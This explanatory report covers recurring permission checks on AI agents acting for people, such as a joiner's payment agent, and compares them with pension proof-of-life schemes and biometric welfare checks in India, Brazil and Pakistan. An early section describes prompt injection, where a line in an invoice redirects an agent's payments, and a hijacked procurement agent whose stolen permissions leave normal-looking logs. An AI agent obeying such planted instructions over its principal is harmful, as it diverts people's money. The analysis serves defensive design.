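# Recurring Identity Checks for AI Agents and the Lessons of Proof-of-Life Schemes

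## Why permission given once to an AI agent needs checking again

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions for someone, such as buying goods, writing to a database or sending messages. Its principal is the person or organisation it acts for, who can withdraw its permission. The relying party is the bank, website or employer that must decide whether to accept what the agent does. The principal usually approves the arrangement once, and the agent can then act on that approval for months. A recurring check is any test repeated after the first approval, whether on a schedule, after particular events or at each action. It is meant to establish whether the agent still has permission, whether its principal still controls it, and whether the requests come from that agent at all. These checks stop some fraud but also shut out some people who have done nothing wrong, and most of the difficulty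 in designing one is balancing the two.

### From the owner's approval to the bank's decision

A joiner who runs a small firm in her own name might want an agent to pay the firm's invoices. She is the principal and her bank is the relying party. When she logs in, the bank names the agent and asks her to let it make payments from the firm's account, up to €2,000 an invoice, for one year. She agrees. The record of this permission, including its limits and end date, is the agent's mandate.

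The bank needs a way to recognise that mandate when the agent connects while the joiner is asleep. It gives the agent a credential, a digital object that the agent presents to gain access. The usual credential is a token issued under OAuth, a standard that lets a program act on a person's account without knowing that person's password. The token is a short piece of text whose fields record who issued it, whose account it concerns, which service should accept it, what it permits and when it expires. The bank digitally signs these fields with a private key that only it holds.

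The agent attaches the token to every payment request, and the bank's payment server runs four tests. It uses the matching public key to confirm that nobody has altered the fields, then checks that the token names this service, that it has not expired, and that it permits the payment. If all four tests succeed, the server makes the payment. Many tokens carry only a coarse permission such as "payments", but a newer extension of OAuth, Rich Authorization Requests, lets them carry finer limits like the €2,000 ceiling.

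The tests establish that somebody logged in as the joiner approved the agent on the day the bank issued the token, and that the token's text has not changed since. None of them checks on the joiner herself. Many systems add a second, longer-lived token, called the refresh token, which the agent exchanges every hour or so for a new short-lived one. At each exchange, the bank can check whether she has cancelled. If nobody has told the bank anything, it issues a new token, and the renewals can continue for the whole year without anyone doing anything.

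People use "verified" loosely to mean identified, authorized or attested, which are separate things in this example. Identifying an agent means establishing which program is making the request. Authorizing it means deciding what that program may do. An attestation is a signed statement, from a party that the relying party trusts, that something about the agent or its principal is true at a given time, such as that the agent is running the software the joiner approved or that the joiner was alive last Tuesday. Her token records an authorization. It identifies the agent only weakly, since another program could present the same text, and it contains no attestation about the current state of the agent or the joiner.

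### What can change after the approval

Suppose that in March the joiner tires of the agent and deletes its app from her phone. Deleting the app does not notify the bank, and any copy of the agent still running on its maker's servers can keep making payments. She might also cancel the permission at the bank. This is revocation, the ending of a credential before its expiry date, but a payment server that checks only the signature and expiry date will still accept the token. The exposure window is the longest time an agent can keep acting after its authority should have ended. With a one-year token and no check for revocation, it is close to a year.

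She might also die. The agent would then keep paying suppliers until a relative or a lawyer wrote to the bank. That may suit everyone for a few weeks, since the suppliers are owed the money, but nobody would be watching the account. If she had incorporated the firm, the company would be the principal and would survive her, but she might not have told anyone else what the agent was doing.

A hijacked agent is a different problem, because its credentials are genuine but it is following someone other than its principal. The joiner's agent reads invoices written by strangers. A line buried in one of them, giving a new account number for a supplier, may be enough to redirect a payment, and all four of the bank's tests would let that payment through. Security researchers call this kind of attack prompt injection. IDMWORKS, a consultancy, reports that in tests by the US National Institute of Standards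 and Technology (NIST) in January 2025, new attack strategies against agents succeeded 81% of the time. That figure is nearly two years old and comes from deliberate attacks on test systems, so it doesn't show how often a joiner's agent would be hijacked.

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, describes a similar, invented case in which an organisation lets an agent handle procurement. To reduce friction, the organisation gives the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only at deployment. Other agents come to trust its outputs. An attacker then takes over a minor tool in the agent's workflow and gains all the agent's permissions, including those for changing contracts and approving payments. The logs look normal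 because a trusted identity performed every action. Every step in the scenario is ordinary, but because the agencies invented it for teaching, it doesn't show how often such attacks happen.

The last possibility is that someone copies the token, which requires no interference with the agent. A plain OAuth token is a bearer token, which works for whoever holds it. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post on agent identity, points out that people often leave such tokens and keys unprotected in configuration files and logs. A thief's requests arrive alongside the real agent's, with the same signature and expiry date. Newer schemes bind the token to a secret key that the agent keeps, so a copied token alone is useless, but many deployments don't use them.

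The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies lean towards checking an AI agent's permissions at every action. If a system checks them only at start-up, an attacker can exploit what the agencies call a stale "allow" decision. Looking up the mandate at each payment shortens the period of exposure after a revocation, but it does not detect a death that nobody has reported or an agent obeying a forged invoice, because in both cases the bank's record has not changed since the day of approval.

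Asking the joiner herself each time would catch more. The agencies want a human to sign off high-impact actions, and, as CyberScoop, a security news site, noted, they leave it to the system's designers and not to the agent to decide which actions those are. The trouble with asking often is consent fatigue. NIST's August post compares it to an attack in which thieves send a victim login prompts until the victim approves one to make them stop. Users of a chatty agent learn to click "allow" without reading, and their approval then proves very little. (The agencies also advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, on which view the joiner should probably go on paying her own invoices.)

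A recurring check has to happen more than once without asking questions constantly, and it has to use evidence that was not already in the token.

### Two ways for a check to go wrong

A wrongful acceptance happens when a check passes someone or something that should have failed, such as a thief who uses a copied token to get a payment. A wrongful rejection happens when a check fails someone or something that should have passed, such as a joiner's own agent trying to pay the timber merchant. Making a given test stricter usually reduces wrongful acceptances but increases wrongful rejections.

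Imagine that the bank gives each agent a score *s* for how far its recent payments depart from its past habits, and suspends any agent whose score exceeds a limit *t*. The two error rates are then

- wrongful acceptance: the probability that *s* ≤ *t*, among agents that should fail;
- wrongful rejection: the probability that *s* > *t*, among agents that should pass.

Lowering *t* makes the test stricter, so the first probability can only fall or stay the same, and the second can only rise or stay the same. Hijacked agents tend to have high scores, but so does an honest agent in the month when the joiner re-equips her workshop, and the limit does not distinguish between them.

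In an invented example, the bank has 10,000 such agents, and someone else controls 20 of them. A lenient limit stops 12 of the 20 and suspends 1% of the honest agents, which affects about 100 firms. A stricter limit stops 16 of the 20 and suspends 4% of the honest agents, which affects about 400 firms. The stricter limit therefore stops four more hijacked agents but interrupts payments for about 300 more firms. Whether it is worth using depends on how much a hijacked agent steals and how much harm a suspension does, but such lopsided numbers are typical of any check on a mostly honest population.

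Reducing one error does not always increase the other. If no honest agent ever scores above 90, lowering the limit from 99 to 90 rejects no honest agents. A different test, based on better evidence, can reduce both errors. Checking a digital signature comes close to this, because forging one is practically impossible and an honest agent with the right key passes every time. Wrongful rejections still happen when keys are lost, clocks are wrong or servers are down, so a scheme needs an override that accepts a legitimate user on other evidence when the standard check fails. However, a thief may also try to use the override.

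### Proof of life as a precedent

Pension schemes have faced the same problem for much longer. A scheme decides once that a person is entitled to a pension, then pays every month, perhaps for thirty years. The entitlement ends at death, which the scheme often cannot observe, especially when the pensioner lives abroad. It therefore asks from time to time for proof of life, meaning evidence that the pensioner is still alive, and may stop paying if none arrives. This closely resembles the case of the joiner's bank, with one grant, a later change that the payer cannot observe, and a repeated demand for evidence. But a dead pensioner cannot answer the letter unaided, whereas an agent can answer an automated challenge in milliseconds whether or not its principal is alive. A check on an agent therefore needs to be designed to cover both the agent and its principal, because a reply from one is not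 evidence about the other.

### Official standards at the end of 2026

The main official effort on agent identity in the United States began with a request for comments on a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), which NIST published on 5 February. The paper proposed a demonstration project at the agency's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence. The centre would apply existing identity standards to agents in its laboratories, using commercial products, and publish a practice guide on how it did so. The candidate standards include OAuth; SPIFFE, a framework that issues cryptographic identities to running programs; and SCIM, a standard for creating, updating and removing identities across many systems.

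In their paper, Booth and colleagues ask the public how to issue, update and revoke agents' keys, and whether authorization policies can change when an agent's circumstances do, for instance when it gains new tools. They also ask how an agent can prove its authority for a specific action, and how to tie its identity to a human's when a human must approve an action. They do not ask how often a principal should reconfirm a mandate, or what should happen to an agent whose principal has died or stopped replying.

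The scope also leaves out the joiner. The project would begin with agents that enterprises run on systems they control, and leave external agents from untrusted sources for later. To the bank, her agent is one of these external agents. NIST's August post acknowledges that consumer cases are harder, because a business has little control over the agent's identity and may struggle to tell the agent from a human, especially when the customer has simply given it a password.

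On 17 February NIST launched a broader programme, the AI Agent Standards Initiative. According to IDMWORKS, its three strands are industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research on agent authentication and identity infrastructure. *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative* (National Law Review, 2026) interprets the initiative, the concept paper and a separate request for information on agent security, taken together, as an admission that existing frameworks do not fit autonomous systems.

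The concept paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the programme entry for a conference talk. Respondents asked for different things. The password company 1Password wants authentication and authorization that adapt in real time as an agent's behaviour changes, in effect a continuous check. SpruceID, which sells digital identity software, puts more weight on limiting what an agent can do, so that a successful prompt injection achieves little; for the joiner, that might mean a fixed list of payees. A respondent under the name astral100 (2026) asked NIST to extend the work to agents on open networks. Two industry coalitions, whose comments Kotz summarised, wanted records that would separate what the human intended from what the agent did after something goes wrong. Vendors have an interest in recommending what they sell,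 but the disagreement is real because constant checking and tight limits are partly substitutes, and a designer with a fixed budget has to choose between them.

On 15 September, NIST (2026) announced final guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens from misuse. Jadhav (2026), in *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems*, describes them as recommendations to government agencies and cloud providers on issuing, verifying and revoking tokens. They cover tokens in general, so they also apply to an agent's token. The August post had announced a sequel on principles for durable agent design, and Booth (2026) continued the series on 27 October with *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*. The entry for Galluzzo's talk of 10 November still described the demonstration project as "planned".

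None of these documents requires anyone to check an agent a second time. The concept paper is an early draft of a voluntary guide, the token guidelines are recommendations, and the agencies of the five governments offer advice. Laws on payments, data protection or contracts may require a particular relying party to repeat a check, even if they don't mention agents. The official work on agents does not yet specify how often to repeat a check, what standard of evidence to apply, or how many legitimate users the check may turn away.

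## How pension schemes check that people are still alive

Pension schemes use four main methods to check that people are still alive, which differ in who does the work and who can cheat. A witness can sign a paper certificate, a machine can compare the pensioner's fingerprints or face with a stored record, or an app can make the same comparison in the pensioner's home. The scheme can also search other records for traces of its pensioners and contact only those it cannot find.

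### How people collect pensions of the dead

In the simplest fraud, a pensioner dies, the family does not tell the pension office, and the payments continue. Paracha (2026), in *Govt has launched a digital pension verification system for pensioners, but why?*, describes how this works in Pakistan, where a relative keeps the bank card and goes on withdrawing the money, and the household is better off until someone reports the death. The family only has to lie when the scheme asks for proof that the pensioner is alive.

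A pensioner's death can go undetected for decades. In July 2010, police in Tokyo found the mummified body of a man listed as the city's oldest male resident, aged 111. He had been dead for about thirty years. His relatives had turned away officials who wanted to visit him, and had drawn pension money in his name. Local governments then searched for their other centenarians, and the justice ministry found that family registers listed about 234,000 people aged 100 or over with no known address. Few of these are likely to have been cases of pension fraud, because the family register is separate from the pension rolls, and many of the missing had probably died in the war or emigrated without anyone recording it.

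An implausible age is worth investigating, but it is a poor reason to stop paying a pension. In January 2026 Brazil's National Social Security Institute, the INSS, told Congress about 35 beneficiaries whom its payment system recorded as 120 or older. According to its *Despacho* (2026), the INSS had settled the birth dates of 23, nearly all of whom were between 58 and 97, and had asked its data company to correct three more. It accepted one birth date, in 1904, as correct. It blocked seven payments until the holders produced documents and proof of life, and sent two cases for investigation as possible error or fraud.

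A bolder fraud is to impersonate the dead person. In a Pakistani case that Paracha reports, someone posed as a pensioner's dead wife and collected Rs4.3 million, and the pension continued for two and a half years after her death. Pakistan's rules have required a biometric check every March and October. If they applied throughout that period, the impostor passed about five checks, possibly with help.

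Officials can also cheat. In the Pakistani city of Hyderabad, someone reactivated around 60 dormant pension accounts of dead municipal employees and allegedly withdrew millions of rupees. An official might also invent a beneficiary, and the scheme could then keep paying indefinitely because there would be no death to report.

### The paper certificate

The scheme posts the pensioner a form, usually once a year. The pensioner takes it to someone on an approved list, such as an official, a bank officer, a doctor or a notary. This witness looks at an identity document, watches the pensioner sign, and then signs and stamps the form. The pensioner posts it back. The pensioner does nearly all the work, and the scheme's evidence is the signature of someone its staff have probably never met.

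According to Paracha, bank staff in Pakistan's older system knew the families, and relatives kept drawing pensions after the pensioner had died by using forged signatures and fake attestations. A witness who signs an attestation may be careless, friendly with the family or bribed, and a pension office that sees only the paper is unlikely to detect this.

Paper life certificates survive partly because they require neither a working fingerprint nor a phone. Pakistan kept them for pensioners whose fingerprints failed or who were too ill or frail for the biometric check at the bank. A family hiding a death could therefore choose the easier test by reporting that the pensioner was too ill to travel. The Philippines also accepts documents alongside a newer face check, according to Biometric Update's *Philippines introduces biometric liveness for retiree proof-of-life verification*. The groups the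 country checks include retirees aged 80 and over, pensioners with disabilities, and survivors.

### The biometric certificate

India's Jeevan Pramaan, or Digital Life Certificate, uses a biometric check instead of a witness. The pensioner gives a fingerprint, iris or face scan, and the system compares it with the record in Aadhaar, the national identity database. If they match, the system issues a certificate that the pension office can retrieve online.

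Pensioners must submit the certificate every year. In 2026, according to Prokerala's *Pensioners must submit Jeevan Pramaan by Nov-end to avoid disruption* (2026), people aged 80 and over could submit it from 1 October and everyone else from 1 November, with a deadline of 30 November for both. If a pensioner misses the deadline, the pension may stop from December, with arrears paid once the certificate arrives. The pensioner still has to act, but can choose a face scan in a government app, a free home visit from the postal bank, a similar visit offered by most other banks, or a trip to an office.

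A daughter who can forge her mother's signature still cannot supply her mother's fingerprint, so a hidden death should come to light at the next deadline, up to a year later. But a fingerprint match shows only that the person at the scanner is the person who enrolled. If the impostor in the Pakistani case had enrolled under the dead wife's name, every later scan would have matched. A bank that tests an agent's key every day likewise depends on having recorded the right key at the start.

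Biometric checks can also fail honest people. Pakistan's identity authority, NADRA, turned to face recognition after finding that fingerprints caused trouble for the elderly and the ill. In August 2026 the government launched a Proof of Life Certificate that pensioners obtain through an app. *Pakistan digital Proof of Life Certificate for pensioners* (Rehman, 2026) reports the prime minister's promise that it would end their six-monthly trips to the bank. NADRA sends the results straight to the government's accounts office, and bank staff no longer verify pensioners by hand. This removes one group of possible accomplices in fraud, although people inside the accounts office could still take part.

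### The app with a face match and a video call

The United Nations Joint Staff Pension Fund introduced its Digital Certificate of Entitlement in 2021 to replace forms that retirees sent by post. The retiree downloads an app, receives an invitation code from the fund, and scans an identity document and their face. A short video call then confirms their identity, and the app issues the certificate. The fund offers a kiosk version for people without a suitable device. It can also use the phone's location when it needs to know where a retiree is.

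The fund records every transaction on a blockchain, a shared ledger that outsiders can audit and that makes later tampering visible. This protects a certificate after the app has issued it and would make it hard for an official to backdate one. It doesn't prevent mistakes in the camera check, and the ledger would preserve them.

Checking from home saves the retiree a journey, but no clerk is present, and a family member may be holding the phone. Many such systems therefore use liveness detection, software that tries to tell a living face from a photograph, a mask or a replayed video. A relative with a good enough fake only has to fool that software. A video call makes faking harder because the official can ask for something unexpected. But the fund lists the call as part of enrolment, so later certificates presumably rely on the face match.

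### Matching against other records

Brazil has gone furthest in sparing pensioners the work of proving they are alive. From 2011, its social security institute (INSS) required a yearly check at the bank. An order of February 2022 shifted the burden to the INSS, which since January 2023 has had to find evidence that each person is alive. It is not allowed to make people travel to a bank or office for the check, though they can still go if they wish.

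The list of acceptable evidence in INSS's *Nova Prova de Vida*, the agency's public guide, is long. It includes:

- voting, vaccination, and treatment in the public health system
- a medical assessment or a visit to an INSS office
- renewing a passport, driving licence or identity card
- taking out a loan or collecting the pension with a biometric check
- logging in to the INSS app with the highest grade of government account
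- filing a tax return, or appearing as a dependant on someone else's

These vary a good deal in how strongly they show that someone is alive. A dead person cannot turn up for a vaccination, but a relative might file a tax return that names her as a dependant. A relative with her phone and passwords, or an AI agent, might also log in as her.

The INSS deals with this by scoring events. CGU's *Relatório de Avaliação* (2023), an audit by the federal comptroller's office, describes the first version, in which each event earned between 10 and 100 points according to how reliably it identified the person. The points then fall linearly to zero over a year, so an event worth *p* points at first is worth *p*(1 − *m*/12) after *m* months. For example, an 80-point visit in January counts for 40 points in July. When a person's total reaches the minimum the INSS sets, the system records them as alive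 until the next cycle.

The INSS has ten months from the pensioner's birthday to collect enough points. If it doesn't, it sends a notice through its app, its telephone line or the bank, and the pensioner has 60 days to do something that the records will show, such as a face scan in the app. The next step is a home visit. The INSS blocks the payment only if the visit fails or is impossible. The block lasts 30 days, then the INSS suspends the benefit, and six months later it ends it. The face scan depends on the electoral database, which is a barrier for migrants that federal prosecutors took up in MPF's *Recomendação 10/2026* (2026).

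This process is gentle but slow. Suppose a pensioner with a birthday on 1 December earns enough points in January 2024 and dies in February, but her death is never recorded in the register. The next cycle opens in December 2024, the INSS finds no proof of life by October 2025, and the notice period then runs until December 2025. The INSS would have paid her pension for about 22 months after her death before it could block payments, and the home visit would add to that. CGU points out that the INSS could recalculate scores more than once a year, since the work is mostly automatic.

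The death register catches most deaths long before this. Registry offices must report each death to the INSS within one working day, and proof of life is meant to catch the deaths the register misses. Brazil's federal audit court, the TCU, compared the register with the health ministry's mortality records for 2016 to 2024 and found 344,273 deaths missing, or 2.7% of the total. It also found deficiencies in 34.9% of the register's entries. Some carried the taxpayer number of a living relative, perhaps because families gave their own number to avoid leaving the box empty. That relative can then appear dead to every agency that consults the register.

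The scheme confirmed that about 30.5 million people were alive in 2025, or 90% of those who needed confirming, according to Imenes's *Calendário do INSS de 2026* (2025). That figure includes people who went to the bank or used the app as well as automatic matches, so the automatic share may be lower. Pensioners who voted in the October 2026 elections needed no other check, according to A8 Sergipe's *Aposentado ou pensionista que votar não precisará fazer Prova de Vida* (2026), published before the vote. Voting confirmed 22 million people, about 8 million of them over 70, according to Imirante's *Voto nas eleições validou prova de vida de 22 milhões de segurados* (2026). If as many people needed confirming as in 2025, one day's voting confirmed roughly two-thirds of them, but Brazil holds elections only every second year.

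The 10% whom the INSS could not confirm as alive in 2025 came to about 3.4 million people. Even if all 344,273 missing deaths were of pensioners whom the INSS was still paying, they would account for only a tenth of that group. The great majority of the group were therefore alive, unless far more deaths are missing from both databases or are registered under the wrong identity.

### What the auditors found, and the freezes

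CGU's auditors judged the launch ineffective. By March 2023 the INSS had signed no agreement to receive another body's data, and the new scoring system held only the INSS's own logs of office visits. Pensioners therefore still had to visit an INSS office to earn points, although the reform was meant to end those trips. The INSS had set no deadlines for sending notices, making home visits or blocking payments, and it had no routine for updating the addresses it needed for the notices and visits. The guide describes the home visit as automatic, but the rule that CGU quotes says only that one may take place.

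CGU also noted that the 2022 reform, by making the bank check voluntary, moved much of the risk of mistaken payments from banks to the INSS. Under rules from October 2021, a bank that recorded a proof of life for a dead customer had to refund everything paid since the death, adjusted for inflation, which gave banks a reason to check carefully.

For long periods, failing the check had no consequence. The government stopped blocking payments in March 2020 because of the pandemic, and O Popular's *Prova de vida do INSS está suspensa até final de novembro* reported a fourth postponement that year. According to Rádio Cultura Foz's *INSS retoma bloqueio de benefícios por falta de prova de vida* (2021), the INSS ordered blocks to resume in May 2021, starting with about 160,000 people who had missed a check due in February 2020. A September 2021 law suspended the requirement until the end of the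 year, and the ministry ruled out blocks throughout 2022 while the INSS built the new system. CGU counts about three years without suspensions for lack of proof.

A later ministerial order against blocking expired on 31 December 2024. Two weeks later, *INSS volta a exigir a prova de vida em 2025* (2025) reported that the requirement was returning, although the INSS was not yet notifying or blocking anyone. Portal Hortolândia reported that within days the ministry suspended blocks for another six months, with the option of six more. By January 2026 the INSS was blocking at least some individual cases, including the seven supposed 120-year-olds, and Tribuna de Minas' *INSS anuncia novas regras de prova de vida* warned that registration errors could lead to temporary blocks that year. Governments may have had several motives for the freezes, but it is hard to act on a list of unconfirmed people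 when most of them are alive.

Thieves now imitate the notices. *INSS alerta para golpe por SMS sobre falta de Prova de Vida* (Scofield, 2026) reports an INSS warning about fake text messages and explains that genuine notices come only through the paying bank's app or a government WhatsApp message. Eight months earlier, Imenes had passed on official advice that INSS staff never use messaging apps to ask for proof of life and never visit homes to carry it out. A pensioner who remembered that advice might well have ignored a genuine WhatsApp notice in August. A bank that asks the joiner to reconfirm her agent's mandate will have to choose a channel she can recognise and keep to it.

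### Which design stops which fraud

The table sets out what follows from the way each design works. It does not give measured rates.

| Fraud | Witnessed paper | Biometric certificate | App with face match | Record matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family hides a death | Weak: a forged or friendly signature is enough | Strong at the next deadline | Strong, unless a fake video fools the software | Good but slow; relatives can create some of the records |
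| Someone poses as the dead person | Depends on the witness | Strong if the dead person had enrolled | Strong if the dead person had enrolled | Weak if the impostor uses the dead person's documents |
| Official revives a dead person's account | Weak | Strong only if the official cannot alter the result | The same, and a public ledger helps | Moderate: the dead leave no new records |
| Official invents a beneficiary | Weak | Moderate: someone must lend a face or finger | Moderate, for the same reason | Moderate: an invented person leaves few traces |

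None of the four stops an official from changing the payment file after the check or redirecting money to another account. If a pensioner dies the day after passing a check, none of them detects the death until the next check. Fraud can also begin at enrolment, because an accomplice who enrols under an invented name can pass biometric checks for the rest of their life.

A relative can also take the money of a pensioner who is alive but too ill to object. All four designs would correctly pass her, because they check only whether she is alive. They do not check who controls her account, and control is what matters when an AI agent has been hijacked.

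### Audited losses and announced benefits

The audited losses in Brazil include both fraud and honest delay. For May 2025, the federal audit court (TCU) identified R$22.7 million in wrongful pension payments linked to deaths that were missing from the register or entered under the wrong identity. That is about 0.035% of a month's benefit spending, based on the 2022 total of more than R$780 billion. Between 2016 and 2024, late registration of deaths led to R$402.3 million in payments to dead people, mostly pensions, and slow reporting by registry offices led to another R$127.7 million. In some cases the payments stopped only 42 months after the death. *TCU Dead Beneficiaries Cost Brazil US$ 863 Million* (Silva, 2026) gives the court's total for 2016 to 2025 and names flawed death records as the main cause.

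Calculating the money saved would require knowing how much of this a check prevented and what the check cost. CGU asked the INSS for cost studies of the new system but received none, and it found no targets or indicators either. Pakistani officials estimate that nearly 1.7 million pensioners will benefit from their system, Philippine authorities believe that liveness detection will help to eliminate fraud, and the UN fund lists fraud prevention among its app's advantages, but none of these statements includes an amount saved.

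TCU found that the average time registry offices took to report a death fell from 13.9 days in 2020 to 2.3 days in 2024. Faster reporting shortens the period of wrongful payment without asking pensioners to do anything.

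## What stricter checks did to fraud and to legitimate claimants

The best measurements of both kinds of error come from welfare programmes that provide food, wages and child benefit. Officials in these programmes repeatedly check who is collecting a benefit or whether a family still qualifies for it, though not all of these checks would reveal a death. Researchers and auditors tracked what happened to legitimate claimants as well as tracking spending. A government that looks only at its spending cannot tell a fraud it has stopped from a legitimate claimant it has turned away, because both appear in the accounts as savings.

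### Fingerprints for food rations in Jharkhand

India's Public Distribution System sells grain to poor households at 80 to 90% below the market price. Each household uses a ration card to buy a fixed monthly amount from a licensed dealer. The dealer can sell the same grain on the open market for several times as much, so he gains whenever a household doesn't collect its grain. In the eastern state of Jharkhand, dealers used to look at the card and write the sale in a ledger that officials rarely audited.

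From August 2016, the state gave dealers fingerprint scanners. A household first had to link its ration card to at least one member's number in Aadhaar, the database behind India's digital life certificates. A linked member then had to scan a finger at every purchase. After three failed scans, the machine could text a one-time code to the member's phone, but the dealer had no manual override.

*Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2020) reports an experiment in which the state let the researchers choose at random which sub-districts got the fingerprint machines first. Of 132 sub-districts, each with about 96,000 people, 87 got them early and 45 waited. The researchers measured leakage, the value of goods that the government sent but no beneficiary received, by comparing the government's shipping records with what about 3,800 households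 said they had received. Because the choice was random, a difference between the two groups in early 2017 can be attributed to the fingerprint check.

The check did not reduce leakage, which was about 20% where dealers had no machines. The estimate ruled out a fall of more than about 2% of the value shipped. One reason is that impersonation and invented households were never the main problem. At most 3% of the sampled cards belonged to households that did not exist. In a typical month 15% of households received nothing, but nearly all of these households existed and wanted their grain. The state also kept sending every dealer his full allocation whatever the machines recorded, so a dealer lost nothing when a customer failed the scan.

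The check added the equivalent of Rs 7 in time and fares to the Rs 41 it had already cost households to collect a month's rations, an increase of 17%. Wasted trips to the shop doubled, from about one every eight months to one every four. The average value of food received barely changed, but the share of households receiving nothing in a given month rose by 2.4 percentage points, which the researchers scale up to nearly 300,000 people.

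That last estimate is shaky on its own because it only just passes a lenient test of statistical significance, but the pattern of losses makes it much more believable. Before the machines arrived, 23% of households had not linked an Aadhaar number to their card. The chance of receiving nothing rose by ten percentage points among these households and did not change significantly among the others. Ten points among 23% of households is 2.3 points overall, which is almost the entire increase.

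The unlinked households were poorer and less educated than the rest. Weak mobile coverage made no measurable difference, although many people had expected it to cause trouble. The exclusion therefore began at enrolment, because the state introduced the check before everyone had what they needed to pass it. The state had linked more than 99% of cards by May 2018, but in the meantime it also deleted about 144,000 cards (6% of the total), and unlinked cards were far more likely to be deleted. Muralidharan and colleagues found that 88% of the deleted cards belonged to real households, although this finding is descriptive and does not come from the experiment.

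### Cutting supplies on the strength of the records

Until July 2017, the state sent each dealer enough grain for every household on his list. It then began using the machines' records to calculate how much he should still have in stock, and sent only the difference, a policy the researchers call reconciliation.

The paper illustrates the difficulty with a hypothetical dealer who distributes 85% of his allocation each month. After eight months the records show 8 × 15% = 120% of a month's supply left over, so the state sends him nothing in the first month and expects him to serve everyone from stock. If he has already sold that stock, his customers go without.

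In the sub-districts that had used the machines for eleven months, the value of grain shipped fell by 37% in July. About two-thirds of that drop was reduced leakage, and the rest was food that beneficiaries no longer received. Where dealers had only two months of records, shipments fell by 19%, and beneficiaries bore 22% of the cut. Across the area that the sample represents, between 1.2 and 1.7 million more people received no rations that month, depending on when the districts outside the study got their machines. Shipments partly recovered over the next three months, but beneficiaries' share of the loss grew. Averaged over all four months, they bore about half of it in the sub-districts with the longer records. Dealers and beneficiaries both complained, and the state suspended the policy in November.

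The evidence for this second stage is weaker because reconciliation began everywhere at once, so there was no group without it for comparison. The researchers projected the trend of the previous six months and measured the departure from it. They also found no comparable drop in sugar, salt and kerosene, which the same dealers sold but the state did not reconcile. Any other explanation would therefore need a cause that affected only rice and wheat in the same month.

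The surveys also showed that households often signed, by fingerprint, for more grain than they took home. Under reconciliation, next month's shipment depended on this month's signatures, so dealer and customer both had a reason to record a full sale. These records were false even though the fingerprints were genuine. A bank that relies on an agent's signed log of its own payments is open to the same problem.

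Muralidharan and colleagues then estimated what would have happened if the state had ignored grain that went missing before July. Dealers in the early group had an average of 7,715 kg recorded against them, and dealers in the late group 3,346 kg. Because this gap arose by chance, the researchers could measure how the losses grew with the recorded balance and extrapolate to a balance of zero. They estimate that with this "clean slate", leakage would have fallen by 77% and beneficiaries would have lost nothing. They also think that a generous manual override and more time to link cards, neither of which Jharkhand tried during the study, could have prevented much of the exclusion that the fingerprint check caused by itself.

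### The dispute over what the trial showed

Writing on the website Ideas for India, Drèze et al. accept most of the trial's findings but object to how the researchers presented them. Drèze et al. had surveyed 890 households in Jharkhand in June 2017 and concluded that the fingerprint check brought "pain without gain". They point out that the randomised part of the trial found the same. Yet newspaper articles and a tweet by the trial's researchers reported that leakage had fallen, and the tweet included an image of a title page with the words "experimental evidence".

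They also question whether the fall in leakage under reconciliation was a real reduction in corruption. In their account, the state withheld new shipments to claw back grain that had leaked months earlier. Some dealers still had part of the old stock and handed it out, so the gap between what the state sent and what people received shrank for a few weeks. That could happen only once. They call the clean-slate estimate very speculative because it relies on noisy data and on an assumption they doubt. They add that reconciliation needs complete sales records, which a smartcard could supply without fingerprints.

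The researchers' most useful point for a designer is that tighter accounting removed an informal override that nobody had designed. They imagine a widow whose worn fingerprints the machine rejects. Before reconciliation, the dealer might give her rice anyway, because it cost him nothing. Afterwards, every sale he cannot record comes out of his own stock, so he is likely to refuse.

Muralidharan and colleagues judge the fingerprint check and reconciliation together, because the check produced the records that made reconciliation possible. Taking both reforms into account, they say that supporters and critics were each partly right. They defend the clean-slate estimate by arguing that it does not extrapolate far beyond the data, since 15% of shops already had balances below a tenth of a month's entitlement. The journal version, Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2025), keeps the original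 conclusion that corruption fell but legitimate beneficiaries were substantially harmed, mainly because of how the state managed the transition.

The critics are right about the experiment itself. The paper reports that the randomised comparison found no fall in leakage, and it concedes that the state could in principle have reconciled supplies using some other kind of record. It is still unclear whether a clean slate would have worked. Jharkhand brought reconciliation back in August 2018, after the last survey, so neither side has data on how the second attempt went.

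### A slower introduction in Andhra Pradesh

The same three economists had earlier studied a similar technology in the southern state of Andhra Pradesh, where the results were much better. The state issued biometric "Smartcards" to people who drew pensions or earned wages on a public employment programme. Their *Building State Capacity* (2016) describes an experiment that randomised the order in which 157 sub-districts, with 19 million people, introduced the cards.

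Andhra Pradesh introduced its biometric Smartcards over several years and let officials pay people by hand when they could not pass the check. Two years after the start, fewer than half of payments used the biometric check. Even so, leakage fell sharply, and Muralidharan and colleagues report no harm to legitimate beneficiaries. Government spending stayed the same because money that had gone to fake or inflated claims now reached people who had earned it. In surveys, 93% of respondents in Andhra Pradesh viewed the Smartcards favourably, compared with 44% for the reforms in Jharkhand.

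The comparison cannot establish that the override made the difference, because the two states also differed in how quickly they introduced the check and whether they made it compulsory. One programme paid cash, while the other supplied grain through dealers who could sell it profitably on the black market. The most important difference was the type of fraud. Much of the leakage in Andhra Pradesh consisted of payments to people who did not exist or had done no work, which an identity check is well suited to stop, but such cases were rare in Jharkhand. The states also had different political priorities, with Andhra Pradesh putting more weight on improving the service and Jharkhand on saving money.

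Andhra Pradesh does show that a biometric check need not shut people out, and that it can reduce fraud even when most payments bypass it. In this case at least, the check remained useful despite a very wide override, which is relevant to any bank that fears an override for honest customers would make its check on agents worthless.

### Child benefit and the flight records

HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the UK's tax authority, pays child benefit to about 6.9 million families. A family generally has to live in the UK to qualify, but it may have no contact with HMRC between a child's birth and sixteenth birthday. In 2025 HMRC used records of international flights to look for families that had moved abroad without telling it, whereas Brazil's pension agency searches records for signs that a person is still alive.

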